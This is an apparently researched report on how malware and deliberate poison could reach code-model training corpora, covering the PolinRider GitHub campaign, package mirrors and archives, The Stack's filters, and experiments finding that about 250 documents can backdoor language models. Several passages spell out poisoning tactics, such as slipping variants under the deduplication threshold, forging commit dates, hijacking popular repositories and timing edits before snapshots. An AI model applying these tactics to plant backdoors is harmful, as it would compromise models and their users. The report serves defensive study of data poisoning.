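The July figures come from OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider Confirmed Footprint Grows 6.5x Since March* (2026), and the figures from the security company Apiiro appear in ThreatRoundup's *PolinRider Has Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos, and Ethereum Steers It* (2026). All are running totals, so they include repositories since cleaned or deleted.

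Part of the early growth came from better searching. GitHub's code search returns at most 1,000 results per query and leaves out forks by default. In April, OpenSourceMalware split its queries into smaller ones and included forks, which alone revealed 157 more infected repositories. It then checked files from 36 randomly chosen new finds, and all 36 contained the malware. But the campaign itself was also growing. Apiiro counted 2,040 repositories hit between October 27 and November 6, or about 185 a day.

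Another security company, SafeDep, reported a new version of the malware in late November. *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026), from The Hacker News, covers this report, but its headline uses Apiiro's much larger count. SafeDep found 375 public repositories across 260 accounts that contained a short Python program for downloading and running further malware. It found no evidence that the program had spread through PyPI or npm.

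### Why the registries caught less of it

PyPI and npm require a separate credential for publishing, so control of someone's GitHub account is not enough to release a new version of their package. On June 23, 2026, the attackers altered several Python projects belonging to one GitHub user. OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider Jumps the Fence to Go, Packagist, npm, PyPI* found no malicious releases from that user on PyPI. In this case, the attack put anyone crawling the source code from GitHub at risk, but not those installing the packages from PyPI.

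The separation isn't perfect. PolinRider's malware also searches infected computers for npm tokens, and the attackers have used hijacked accounts to publish malicious npm packages. An owner who doesn't notice the changes may also publish them with the next release.

Two other package systems have no such barrier. Modules for the Go programming language and most packages on Packagist, the PHP registry, come directly from their source repositories, so anyone who can change a package's repository can publish a new version. OpenSourceMalware found traces of PolinRider in more than 80 Go modules and 10 Packagist packages, although the attackers had not adapted the malware to either system.

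A code corpus resembles Go and Packagist in that nobody has to publish a file to it separately. Whatever is on the main branch when a crawler copies the repository can go in.

### How long the infected repositories stayed up

OpenSourceMalware gives no typical lifetime for an infected repository, but its reports contain several clues. The most precise comes from a Go module with a malicious commit dated December 2024. OpenSourceMalware checked the commit against GH Archive, an independent record of GitHub activity, and found that the developer's account had actually uploaded it on June 8, 2026. The security company Nextron had found it by June 26, so it went undetected for at most 18 days.

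This module was probably not typical. Nextron was scanning Go modules for a known malicious file, and modules are easier to check systematically than millions of personal repositories. The campaign may have started in February 2025, more than a year before OpenSourceMalware first described it. Some repositories could have been infected for much of that time, but we can't tell how long any one of them was infected from the campaign's start date.

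Maintainers started deleting malicious files disguised as fonts on May 16, ten weeks after OpenSourceMalware's first public report. These are the first removals in its timeline, though some owners may have acted earlier without anyone recording it. An owner who removes the malicious code but not the malware on their computer risks another infection. At least one repository contained both an older and a newer version of the malicious code, which suggests that the attackers had come back before anyone cleaned it.

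Of the 2,417 infected repositories that OpenSourceMalware found in July, only two were among the 1,951 it had known about in April. The estimation method used earlier for the Phylum and Tianwen lists would give 1,951 × 2,417 / 2 ≈ 2.4 million infected repositories, which is implausibly high, so something other than chance must have kept almost all the April repositories out of the July results. Perhaps their owners had cleaned or deleted them, in which case most of these infections were gone within three months of the April count. But if OpenSourceMalware looked for different files in July or skipped repositories it already knew, the small overlap is not evidence of cleaning.

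Eight of the 13 accounts behind 16 of the infected Go modules had disappeared when OpenSourceMalware checked, but it is unclear whether GitHub suspended them or the developers deleted them. The modules remained available from Go's download service, which keeps its own copies.

Repositories have stayed infected after the discovery of other campaigns too. The security company StepSecurity described one in which attackers stole GitHub tokens through malicious code editor extensions and used them to alter hundreds of Python repositories, starting in March 2026. It warned that some might still contain the malicious code.

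The evidence therefore suggests that infected repositories often last for weeks, and some perhaps for months, far longer than litellm's two and a half hours. A single crawl of GitHub at a random moment in a given year has about a 0.03% chance of falling within a window as short as litellm's, and about a 5% chance of falling within an 18-day window.

### What a crawler would have collected

Tu and colleagues stopped downloading repositories in October 2025, so their corpus can't contain the 2,040 infections from the following autumn and probably misses most of the earlier ones. A similar crawl today could still collect any repositories that remain infected. If all 7,609 were still infected, they would make up about one in 25,000 of the 192 million repositories on Tu and colleagues' list.

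Much of the malware would probably not reach a model. In July, 94% of the newly found repositories had it in configuration files. These files are often nearly identical across projects, so deduplication would remove many copies. The code is also deliberately scrambled, so a filter for machine-generated text might reject it. A corpus of source code would normally exclude the files disguised as fonts, because they don't have the names of code files.

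SafeDep's Python program could get further, because it is only 58 lines long and sits where Python projects often keep helper code or test settings. If each of the 375 repositories contained one nearly identical copy, between 1 and about 190 copies would survive deduplication, depending on the rule.

The program might also go unnoticed for longer because it often doesn't run. In three infected applications that SafeDep examined, the start-up commands in the documentation never reached the malicious code, according to Ransomfeed's *PolinRider installa loader Python in 375 repository GitHub utilizzando Ethereum*. An infection that doesn't run is useless to a thief, but it would help someone trying to poison a model, since the crawler would still collect the file and the application's users would have no reason to suspect anything.

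PolinRider's malware would therefore make rather ineffective poison, but the attackers' access to repositories would be useful to a poisoner. The attackers have changed files in thousands of established repositories under the names of real developers. They could instead have added ordinary-looking code designed to influence models trained on it.

They could also have made it look old. OpenSourceMalware checked the commit dates of 64 Go modules in the campaign and found 43 forged, 5 genuine and 16 impossible to verify. A corpus builder who applied a cooldown based on commit dates would have accepted the module from June 8, 2026 on the day it appeared, because its malicious code seemed 18 months old.

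## What survives after a package is removed

When a registry removes a malicious package, other copies remain until someone deletes them too. Anyone who builds a corpus from a mirror or an archive can therefore collect a file long after its original host removed it.

### How mirrors copy a registry

A mirror is a server that keeps a copy of a registry, usually so that people nearby can install packages faster. Its operator runs a program that regularly checks the registry for changes and downloads new files. Files that are no longer in the registry are harder to handle, and mirroring tools differ in what they do with them.

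*package manager mirroring* (2026), an overview of these tools, describes mirrors that delete removed packages and mirrors that keep them. Mirrors of Debian, a version of Linux, make an exact copy on a schedule, so packages removed from the original also disappear from the mirror. Pulp, which can mirror many kinds of registry, lets the operator choose. Its "additive" policy adds new packages and keeps everything it has already copied, while two other policies make the mirror match the registry.

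When a user of bandersnatch, the main tool for mirroring PyPI, asked how to keep packages that PyPI had removed, a maintainer replied that the tool never deletes anything unless the operator runs a separate "verify" command. The documentation says deletion is optional even then, and bandersnatch's *Mirror Configuration* lists no setting that would make it automatic.

Older versions of bandersnatch, a tool for mirroring PyPI, had a setting that made a mirror delete packages that PyPI had removed. A configuration file hosted by OpenDev warns operators of official mirrors that they need to leave it on. Some operators evidently turned it off, because the release notes in bandersnatch's *Mirroring tool that implements the client (mirror) side of PEP 381* list a bug fix for them in April 2016. Before that fix, their mirrors still deleted a package if PyPI removed it completely.

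In bandersnatch's *Packages are not automatically deleted + delete CLI bugs*, a maintainer explains that automatic deletion is difficult because PyPI doesn't give mirrors a convenient list of what to delete. The tool would have to go through all the files on disk, which is slow. The maintainer also considers the leftover files fairly harmless, because bandersnatch updates the index pages that the installer reads, so the installer doesn't find deleted versions. The operator who had raised the problem still worried that people could download the files. Updating the index wouldn't stop a program that collects files by going through a server's folders.

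Another operator described a case involving the malicious package tohoku-tus-iot-automation in a request to the developers of bandersnatch. The operator's mirror copied the package on March 6. By March 7, bandersnatch had detected that PyPI no longer had the package, but it kept the copy. Staff found the copy while troubleshooting and deleted it by hand on March 18, at least 11 days after PyPI removed the package.

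Mirrors can also copy new packages quickly. Bandersnatch's sample schedule starts an update every two minutes. At that rate, a mirror would have had about 75 chances to copy the malicious litellm versions before PyPI quarantined them.

### How much malware the mirrors held

For their 2023 study, Guo, Xu and colleagues searched 14 mirrors for 2,035 malicious PyPI packages. The mirror at Tsinghua University in Beijing still had 81.62% of them, and the one run by the internet company Tencent had 66.93%. During their 2024 trial on PyPI, Guo, Liu and colleagues checked six of the same mirrors again:

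| Mirror | Packages, 2023 study | Packages, 2024 trial | Versions, 2024 trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | 1,661 | 1,039 | 2,010 |
| Beijing Foreign Studies University | 1,638 | 1,034 | 2,005 |
| Tencent | 1,362 | 1,225 | 1,650 |
| Douban | 369 | 1,219 | 1,649 |
| Huawei | 88 | 2 | 5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The two teams may have searched for different packages, so the lower number for Tsinghua in 2024 doesn't show that anyone had cleaned the mirror. But Alibaba Cloud and Huawei had almost none of the malware in either study, so a PyPI mirror can evidently stay fairly clean if its operator sets it up that way.

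Guo, Liu and colleagues report more than 4,500 malicious packages for 2024, but this total seems to count many of them more than once. The counts for the six mirrors add up to 4,520. The two university mirrors have nearly identical counts, as do Tencent and Douban, which suggests that each pair held much the same packages. If so, there were roughly 1,200 to 2,300 distinct packages.

The 81.62% is also too high as an estimate of how much removed malware survives. Guo, Xu and colleagues started from lists of malicious package names and looked for the files. When PyPI no longer had a package, they tried four mirrors, including Tsinghua's and Tencent's. A package that had disappeared everywhere was unlikely to enter their sample of 2,035, so the percentage is high partly because much of the sample came from the mirrors.

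Zhou and colleagues kept the names of packages they couldn't find, which makes their data better for this purpose. They obtained 9,141 of 23,730 malicious packages, but most of these came from collections that other researchers had already published. Security companies and bloggers usually publish only names and version numbers, so Zhou and colleagues had to search the mirrors for those packages. Their breakdown by source lists 12,962 such packages, of which they found 2,471 (19%).

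Zhou and colleagues found 45% of the packages reported by Tianwen, 9% of those reported by Phylum and none of the 664 reported by Socket. They suggest that some of the missing packages were removed quickly, and that others were so old that the mirrors had since synchronised with the registry and dropped them. The second explanation applies only to mirrors that copy the registry's deletions.

Perhaps a fifth of removed malware is still on some public mirror, though a mirror that adds packages and never deletes them will keep nearly everything it has copied. Mirror operators do act on reports. Tsinghua and Tencent both removed the packages that Guo, Liu and colleagues reported. The researchers sensibly waited for PyPI to remove each package before they contacted the mirrors, to avoid revealing it too early, so the mirrors were always the last to act.

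### Downloads after discovery

Guo, Xu and colleagues measured some very long residual periods. For two packages, libpeshka and djanga, the last download came about 1,500 days after discovery. A third, colorwed, was downloaded 1,605 times after it had been identified as malware.

They attribute this mainly to mirrors, but their data can't show it. The dates come from PyPI's download records on Google Cloud, which cover only files served by PyPI itself, so they don't include installs from a mirror such as Tsinghua's. They also found recent downloads of 37 packages that were on none of the 14 mirrors, and concluded that many other mirrors must still have them. But PyPI itself served those downloads too, so they aren't evidence of other mirrors.

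The late downloads must have come from PyPI's own servers. In some cases PyPI may not have removed the package yet, since a database can list a package as malicious before the registry acts. In others, the file may have stayed available after the package was removed. Marshall (2026) tested this by uploading a harmless package to PyPI and deleting it. The deletion removed the package's entry from the website and from the interface that installers use, but the file stayed on PyPI's file server at the same address. PyPI's administrators may be more thorough with malware than with a package that its owner deletes. If they aren't, anyone who has kept the link may still be able to download the original malicious file.

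### Archives that are meant to last

Some people keep deleted packages on purpose, usually for good reasons. In *An index for deleted PyPI packages / versions*, a developer complains that Google has several times withdrawn versions of jaxlib, a numerical library. Withdrawing a version can suddenly stop other people's projects from building. The developer helped fund StableBuild, a company that copies all of PyPI every day and offers any deleted package or version as a free download. Its collection goes back to September 2023.

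A daily copy misses many short-lived packages but would catch nearly everything that stays up longer than a day. It would have had about an 11% chance of catching the malicious litellm versions, which were up for two and a half hours. Unless StableBuild filters out malware, its index of deleted packages should contain a lot of it, because malware is one of the main things PyPI deletes.

Software Heritage, a non-profit archive, does something similar for source code in general. It copies public repositories from GitHub and other sites, as well as packages from registries such as PyPI and npm, and keeps them when the originals disappear. People can ask it to remove material, for example for copyright or privacy reasons, but deleting a repository from GitHub doesn't delete it from the archive. Software Heritage also stores each distinct file only once, however many repositories contain it, so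 before removing a malicious file it would have to check whether any legitimate project includes the same one.

Forks preserve code even when nobody intends to archive it. When the owner of a public GitHub repository deletes it, other users' public forks stay online. If the owner instead removes malicious code from the original, the code stays in each fork until that fork's owner brings in the change. Attackers also use forks to distribute their own malware. Guo, Xu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Cao and Dolan-Gavitt examined forks of 68 popular cryptocurrency projects and found 26 forks that contained malware.

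Deduplication would often remove malicious code that survives in a fork. Suppose a popular project removes ten malicious lines from a long file, but a forgotten fork still has them. The two files are almost identical, so deduplication would normally keep only one. Tu and colleagues prefer repositories with more stars, so they would usually keep the clean file. A rule that picks at random would keep the infected one half the time. If the owner has deleted the original, the fork's version may be the only one left.

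### Malware kept for research

Researchers who study malicious packages need examples after the registries delete them, so several teams maintain collections. Guo, Xu and colleagues published theirs on GitHub. It started with 2,035 PyPI packages, and Guo, Liu and colleagues later took 9,552 from it for a study. Zhou and colleagues could also freely download 1,397 packages from the security company Datadog and 1,195 from the 2020 study of PyPI, npm and RubyGems. The collection that Ohm and colleagues began is harder to get, as Zhou and colleagues sent its maintainers dozens of requests.

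Any crawler that copies GitHub repositories can copy a public collection hosted there, but how much of it the crawler can read depends on the file format. If a collection stores packages as the compressed archives that registries distribute, a corpus builder who keeps only text files will discard them. Malware researchers often put samples in password-protected archives so that nobody runs one by accident and virus scanners don't interfere, which also prevents crawlers from reading them. Only unpacked code is likely to get into a corpus. Guo, Xu and colleagues' dataset has a little unpacked code, including 253 snippets that they extracted from packages by hand and saved as separate files.

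Ordinary repositories contain far more readable malware than these collections do. The same dataset includes 2,355 malicious projects found on GitHub, which contain 54,460 Python files, while the 2,035 PyPI packages contain 3,355. Blocking only the research collections would therefore do little to keep malware out of a training corpus.

### What could still reach a corpus

Some of these copies are more likely than others to end up in training data. Tu and colleagues took their code directly from GitHub, where they could have found forks and any unpacked malware collections. BigCode, a research collaboration, built The Stack v2 from Software Heritage. Package mirrors are a less obvious source, because their packages are compressed and much of the same code is on GitHub in a more convenient form. But someone could use them. The bandersnatch user who wanted to keep deleted packages was building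 a research dataset of everything on PyPI. Still, the mirror studies are mostly useful as evidence that deletions don't spread by themselves, even between organisations that are in regular contact and have a tool for passing deletions on.

An archive also gives a corpus builder more chances to collect a malicious file. An archive that visits every repository once a month has about a 60% chance of copying an infection that lasts 18 days, as the PolinRider Go module's did, compared with about 5% for a single crawl in a year. Once the archive has a copy, a builder could take the file from it years later, however quickly the original was removed.

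Whether the builder takes the infected version depends on how the infection ended. If the owner cleaned the repository, the archive records the clean version on its next visit, and a builder who uses only the latest version of each repository gets it. If the owner or GitHub deleted the repository, the archive can't visit it again, so the infected version remains the latest one in the archive. Deleting a poisoned repository is the surest way to protect people who would otherwise download it from GitHub, but for a corpus built from an archive, it would be better to clean the repository and leave it online until the archive visits again.

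## What audits of code corpora show

After a crawler copies a file, the file must still pass the corpus builder's filters. The Stack, a series of public code corpora, is a useful example because its builders have documented most of the process. BigCode, led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, released the first two versions, and Hugging Face released the third in July 2026. Nvidia and JetBrains have trained models on the earlier versions, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, which teaches machine learning.

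### From GitHub to the training set

For version 3, Hugging Face listed every GitHub repository that appeared in GH Archive or Software Heritage. Its crawler saved only the latest state of each repository's default branch and finished on August 7, 2025. It skipped binary files, files over 5 megabytes and forks with fewer than five stars. That left snapshots of 224 million repositories.

The corpus includes repositories that aren't forks even if they have no stars. The first entries in Hugging Face's preview include a practice navigation bar and a survey about music, both with no stars and no forks. People are least likely to notice malware in obscure repositories like these.

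Almost a year passed between the crawl and the release. GitHub must have taken down some malicious repositories in that time, but Hugging Face describes no step for removing them from the corpus. It does remove repositories at their developers' request.

The next stages discard most of the data:

| | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| After near-deduplication | 32.1 TB | 99.3 TB |
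| Training set | 2.0 TB | 15.9 TB |

Near-deduplication removed about half of version 2 but only 13% of version 3. A bug that discarded more files from version 2 than BigCode intended may explain part of the difference. Quality filters and size limits then removed 84% of what was left of version 3. The training set still contains at least one file from each of 173 million repositories, more than three quarters of the original total.

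Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) give the exact quality rules in *Name of the Stack v2*, and Hugging Face reused them with small changes. For most programming languages, the rules exclude files with an average line length above 100 characters or any line longer than 1,000. They also exclude files in which less than a quarter of the characters are letters, files marked near the top as generated by a program, and files with large blocks of encoded data.

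These rules probably catch a lot of malware by accident. Attackers often hide code from virus scanners by packing it into one very long line or an encoded block, and the rules reject files that contain either. They would still let through poison written as ordinary-looking code.

Some files drop out for reasons unrelated to their content. Lozhkov and colleagues cut JavaScript from 277 to 200 gigabytes to keep it from dominating the corpus, so a typical JavaScript file had about a 72% chance of staying. Hugging Face also limits JavaScript in version 3. An attacker could make up for such losses by uploading a few more files.

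In a final step, Hugging Face uses a model called StarPII to find names, email addresses, passwords, access keys and IP addresses in the remaining files, and replaces them with placeholders. If a malicious program downloads its second stage from an IP address, the training copy should contain a harmless made-up address instead. StarPII doesn't look for domain names, so if the program uses one, it would stay in the training copy.

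### How similar two files can be

Near-deduplication is the only one of these stages that directly limits how many copies of a file a poisoner can get into the corpus. Hugging Face breaks each file into overlapping sequences of five tokens and estimates the Jaccard similarity of two files, which is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

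Files with a similarity of at least 0.7 go into the same group, and the training set keeps one file from each group.

The threshold is less strict than it sounds, because one changed token affects five sequences. A file of 1,000 tokens has 996 sequences. If they are all different and a second version changes 36 tokens spread across the file, that version has 180 new sequences and shares the other 816. The similarity is 816 / 1,176 ≈ 0.69, so the corpus would keep both. Two programmers who solved the same problem separately would differ by far more than 36 tokens.

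Deduplication works better against copies that change gradually. If file A resembles B, and B resembles C, all three end up in one group even if A and C are less than 70% similar. A large set of slightly varied copies can therefore shrink to a single file.

When a file has several copies, both versions of The Stack favour the one from the repository with the most stars, and then the most forks. This usually keeps the clean original of a popular project.

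Most repositories have few stars, though, so the remaining tiebreaks matter. Version 2 chose the file with the latest commit date. Version 3 prefers a permissive licence and then the oldest repository. Using the repository's age is an improvement because GitHub itself records when a repository is created, whereas an attacker can forge a commit date, as the PolinRider attackers did.

Neither rule helps if the attacker has broken into the original repository. The repository keeps its stars, forks and age, so its infected file would be chosen over a clean copy in someone else's project. Choosing the most popular copy assumes that it is the most trustworthy, and attackers hijack repositories to exploit that assumption.

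### What the malware scan found

BigCode has removed malware from The Stack since early 2023. Its release list, *The Stack*, describes the malicious files left out of version 1.2 as "not exhaustive". For version 2, Lozhkov and colleagues scanned the source code, pull requests, notebooks and issues with ClamAV, a free virus scanner, and extra signatures from the group SaneSecurity. They removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%.

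A signature is a pattern taken from malware that somebody has already analysed, so the scan counted files that matched known patterns. The number of malicious files could be very different. Lozhkov and colleagues also left out the signatures most likely to raise false alarms, which is sensible for a corpus of 654 million files but presumably lowered the scanner's recall.

The number of malicious files is 59,442 × p / r, where p is the share of flagged files that really are malicious and r is the scanner's recall. If every flagged file was malicious but the scanner caught only one in ten malicious files, 0.09% of all files would be malicious. If the scanner caught every malicious file but half the files it flagged were harmless, the figure would be 0.0045%. Lozhkov and colleagues report neither p nor r.

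The types of files it flagged suggest it had low recall for the malware people publish on registries today. The most common signature, with 11,876 matches, was for malicious VBScript, an old Windows scripting language. Two of the ten most common signatures were for spam. Plain text, HTML, JavaScript and VBScript together accounted for about 43,000 flagged files.

Python wasn't among the ten languages with the most flagged files. The tenth, JSON, had 547, so the scanner can't have flagged more than 547 of the roughly 57 million Python files in version 2. Guo, Xu and colleagues' malware dataset contains 54,460 Python files from malicious GitHub projects. Many of those files are probably harmless on their own, and The Stack may not include all the projects. Even so, a scanner that recognised malicious Python well would probably have flagged more.

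Virus scanners can also disagree about the same file. In *Trojan in common_voice dataset?*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user reports that Windows Defender found a trojan in an audio recording from a speech dataset. Hugging Face's staff scanned the recording with ClamAV, which found nothing wrong. Another user had received warnings about files in a code dataset, though these were only text and could not run. Such files are little threat to the computer that stores them, but a model trained on them can still learn from the text.

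### What nobody scanned

Lozhkov and colleagues didn't scan for malware in the Stack Overflow questions, Wikipedia articles, scientific papers, mathematical texts and software documentation that they included in their training data alongside code. These sources make up about 68 billion of the 913 billion tokens in their largest training set, or 7.5%.

The documentation is the part of the corpus most closely connected to package registries. Lozhkov and colleagues took the names of the most popular libraries from Libraries.io, looked them up on 13 package managers, including npm and PyPI, and crawled the libraries' homepages. When they didn't use a homepage, they took the README or other documentation from the registry. The documentation came to 1.6 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the corpus.

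Starting from popular libraries should keep out nearly all typosquats, which few people download. It offers less protection against hijackings, because a library stays popular after someone breaks into its account or website. Documentation also tells people which packages to install, so an attacker who changed a few installation commands could teach a model to recommend a malicious package. A virus scanner would find nothing it recognises in the altered page.

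Version 3 leaves out this separate documentation but still includes README files from repositories. Hugging Face may not have scanned it for malware, which would fit its warning about malicious code. *The Stack v3*, which documents the full corpus, covers deduplication, licences and personal data but mentions no search for malware. However, Hugging Face says much of its process follows version 2, so it could have run a scan without listing it.

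Version 3 makes a malicious file fairly easy to find, but only after somebody has identified it as malicious. The full corpus records each file's SHA-1 hash, a fingerprint calculated from its contents, along with every repository that contains the file. It also keeps near-duplicates and labels each group of them, so someone who knows one malicious file could look up its hash and then find similar files.

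### Bought stars

GitHub stars are for sale, which matters to anyone who relies on them to choose between copies. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched GitHub's public activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns: accounts that starred a single repository and then did almost nothing else, and groups of at least 50 accounts that starred the same repositories within short periods. Sellers find such patterns hard to avoid because they have to deliver the stars on time.

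"Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub" reports about six million suspected fake stars. It then counts only repositories that received more than 50 fake stars in a single month, with fake stars making up most of that month's total and over a tenth of the all-time total. This left 18,617 repositories. In July 2024, the worst month, 16.66% of all repositories that gained at least 50 stars were in this group.

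The method seems fairly reliable. It found 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign that had used fake stars. By January 2025, 90.42% of the repositories it identified had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. Most of the missing repositories were named as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues infer that they were probably malware.

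Attackers are still using this method. *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that 1,559 GitHub repositories and 3,501 Hugging Face pages advertised fake game cheats. At least one of the installers contained a data-stealing program. *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд* (Antipov, 2026) adds that the deception included hundreds of thousands of stars. If they all went to the GitHub repositories, each repository had well over 100 stars on average.

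Campaigns like these probably contribute little to a code corpus. About 84% of the repositories that He and colleagues identified were active for less than ten days. If those repositories also disappeared that quickly, a single crawl at a random time of year would have at most about a 3% chance of catching any given one. Many such repositories contain little more than a README and a link to a program, and a crawler that skips binary files would not collect the program.

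For someone who wanted to poison a corpus, fake stars would be useful mainly when competing copies have similar star counts. Sellers often set a minimum order of 50 stars. That is ten times what a fork needs to get into version 3, and enough to outrank any original with fewer than 50 stars, but not a project with thousands.

A poisoner with original files wouldn't need stars. Version 3 keeps any file that has no near-duplicates and passes the other filters, even if its repository has no stars. Cleaning up the star counts would therefore protect existing projects from malicious copies, but it wouldn't prevent the easiest method, which is to write new files to influence a model.

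A minimum star count would block that route for poisoners who don't buy stars, but it would also exclude most of GitHub, including a lot of good code. A builder could combine the minimum with a search for fake stars, but He and colleagues' method ignores repositories with fewer than 50 suspicious stars, so a poisoner could easily buy enough to meet a minimum of five or ten without being detected.

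GitHub removes some fake stars. Hao He and colleagues found several malicious repositories that had lost all their stars but were still online. They suspect that GitHub had deleted the fake accounts without checking which repositories those accounts had promoted. A crawler would then get an accurate star count and still collect the malicious files.

### Changing a dataset after its publication

Before anyone had studied these filters as a defence, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an attacker could be sure of getting material into a dataset. It describes two methods that depend on when somebody copies the data, though they don't involve code.

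The first method, split-view poisoning, works on datasets that consist of links. LAION-400M, for example, was published as a list of web addresses and captions for about 400 million images, which users had to download separately. Some of the domains later expired, so an attacker could buy them and serve different images to everyone who downloaded the dataset afterward.

At prices from July 2023, domains that hosted 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, cost no more than $60 a year. Domains that hosted the same share of COYO-700M, another large image dataset, also cost no more than $60 a year. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could already buy domains that hosted 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000 in total, because collecting the dataset had taken almost a year.

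Carlini and colleagues also tested whether so few images could matter by replacing 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and training a model on the result. The model misidentified the targeted picture in 60% of attempts. They bought some expired domains too, and over six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had. The only suspicious domain among those they checked belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

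The usual remedy is to publish a hash of each file along with its address, so that a downloader can reject any file that has changed. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes. The most popular downloading tool gained an option to check them. Three large datasets that came out after the first version of their paper had no hashes.

Checking hashes can make a dataset builder discard a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Websites had resized or re-encoded most of the others.

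Code corpora can avoid this problem because a code file doesn't normally need resizing. Version 2 of The Stack identified each file by an ID based on its contents, and users fetched the files from Software Heritage. Version 3 includes the files themselves. In both cases, changes to a repository after the crawl can't alter what users of the dataset receive, which also means that any poison present at the crawl stays in the dataset.

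### Getting in just before the snapshot

The second method, frontrunning, targets sources that people clean regularly. Wikipedia's editors undo much of the vandalism within minutes, but many language models train on official copies of the encyclopedia. Wikipedia copied its English articles on the 1st and 20th of each month, in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would copy a given article. An attacker could make a malicious edit just before then, and the copy would preserve it even if an editor soon undid it.

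This method requires good timing but no money. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits, without making any of their own, that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English articles. Across the other languages they examined, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. They point out that bans and limits on editing would make such a large attack unlikely. But an attacker targeting one subject would need only a few articles.

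Carlini and colleagues calculate that if Wikipedia held each copy for a day before release and applied its trusted editors' corrections, the share of malicious edits caught in time would rise from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues don't report any change to the schedule.

GitHub is easier to poison than Wikipedia in one respect, because nobody patrols other people's repositories and undoes their changes. An attacker can upload a file to their own repository and leave it there until a crawler collects it. Knowing the crawl date would help mainly an attacker who had broken into someone else's repository and expected the owner to notice. That date is also harder to predict than it is for Wikipedia. The data in the three versions of The Stack end in 2022, 2023 and 2025, with no regular timetable.

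### What closed laboratories disclose

The Stack shows how one group filters its code, but the laboratories behind the most widely used models disclose little about their filters. Hugging Face notes that most code models are trained on data that outsiders never see. In 2024, Lozhkov and colleagues made the same complaint about Code Llama and DeepSeekCoder, whose developers had released the models but not the training data.

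A large laboratory could do much better than a virus scanner by having a language model read every file or by running suspicious programs in isolation. It may also have skipped malware scanning because its quality filters seemed to be enough. Outsiders can't tell which approach a laboratory took, and they can't measure how much poison a filter misses unless they have access to the filter or the data.

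Secrecy makes an attack harder to plan because a poisoner can't test files against filters they haven't seen. But the poisoner doesn't need to know which laboratory will collect a file. Posting it on GitHub is free, and every crawler that visits can copy it.

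## Controlled experiments on poisoning code models

A malicious file in a corpus helps an attacker only if a model learns from it. Researchers test how much poisoned data that takes by adding some to a training set, training a model and checking whether it learned the intended behaviour.

Many earlier experiments assumed that the percentage of training data an attacker poisons determines whether the attack succeeds. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, for example, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) mostly assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the training data. The assumption seems reasonable because clean examples should dilute the poisoned ones, and it would mean that large models are hard to attack. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 150,000 documents of 1,700 tokens each.

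### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb, so the largest received more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

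Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The two smaller models were also trained on half and on twice the usual amount of text. Every combination was run three times, for a total of 72 models. The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. An attack counted as successful if perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable each token is, rose by more than 50.

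The attack raised perplexity by more than 200 at all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The poisoning rate fell by a factor of more than 20 from the smallest model to the largest without weakening the attack.

Charts published by Anthropic suggest that larger models needed slightly less poison, if anything. The 600-million-parameter model began to write gibberish after training on 150 to 250 poisoned documents, and the two largest models did so after about 100 to 125. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could make up for the extra clean text in their training data.

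Souly and colleagues got a similar result with a different behaviour, switching from English to German. They continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, at poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack worked less well when many poisoned examples fell into the same batch, the group of examples used to compute one update. This would hardly affect an attacker with a few hundred files in a corpus of billions.

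They also poisoned the data for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. The poison was meant to make the model answer dangerous requests if they came with a trigger, and refuse them otherwise. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo showed the same pattern. But developers usually choose fine-tuning data more carefully than web text, so an attacker would find it harder to insert poisoned examples.

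### How far the number applies

Anthropic explains that the researchers chose gibberish as the behaviour to plant partly because they could measure it directly after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large corpus. Other behaviours, such as writing vulnerable code, often show up reliably only after fine-tuning. Earlier researchers had found these harder to plant than gibberish, and it is unclear whether 250 documents would be enough.

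The models were also small by current standards. The largest trained on 260 billion tokens, while Lozhkov and colleagues' largest training set for The Stack v2 has 913 billion. The results show no sign that the required number starts to rise at some point, but nobody has published the same experiment at the scale of a leading commercial model.

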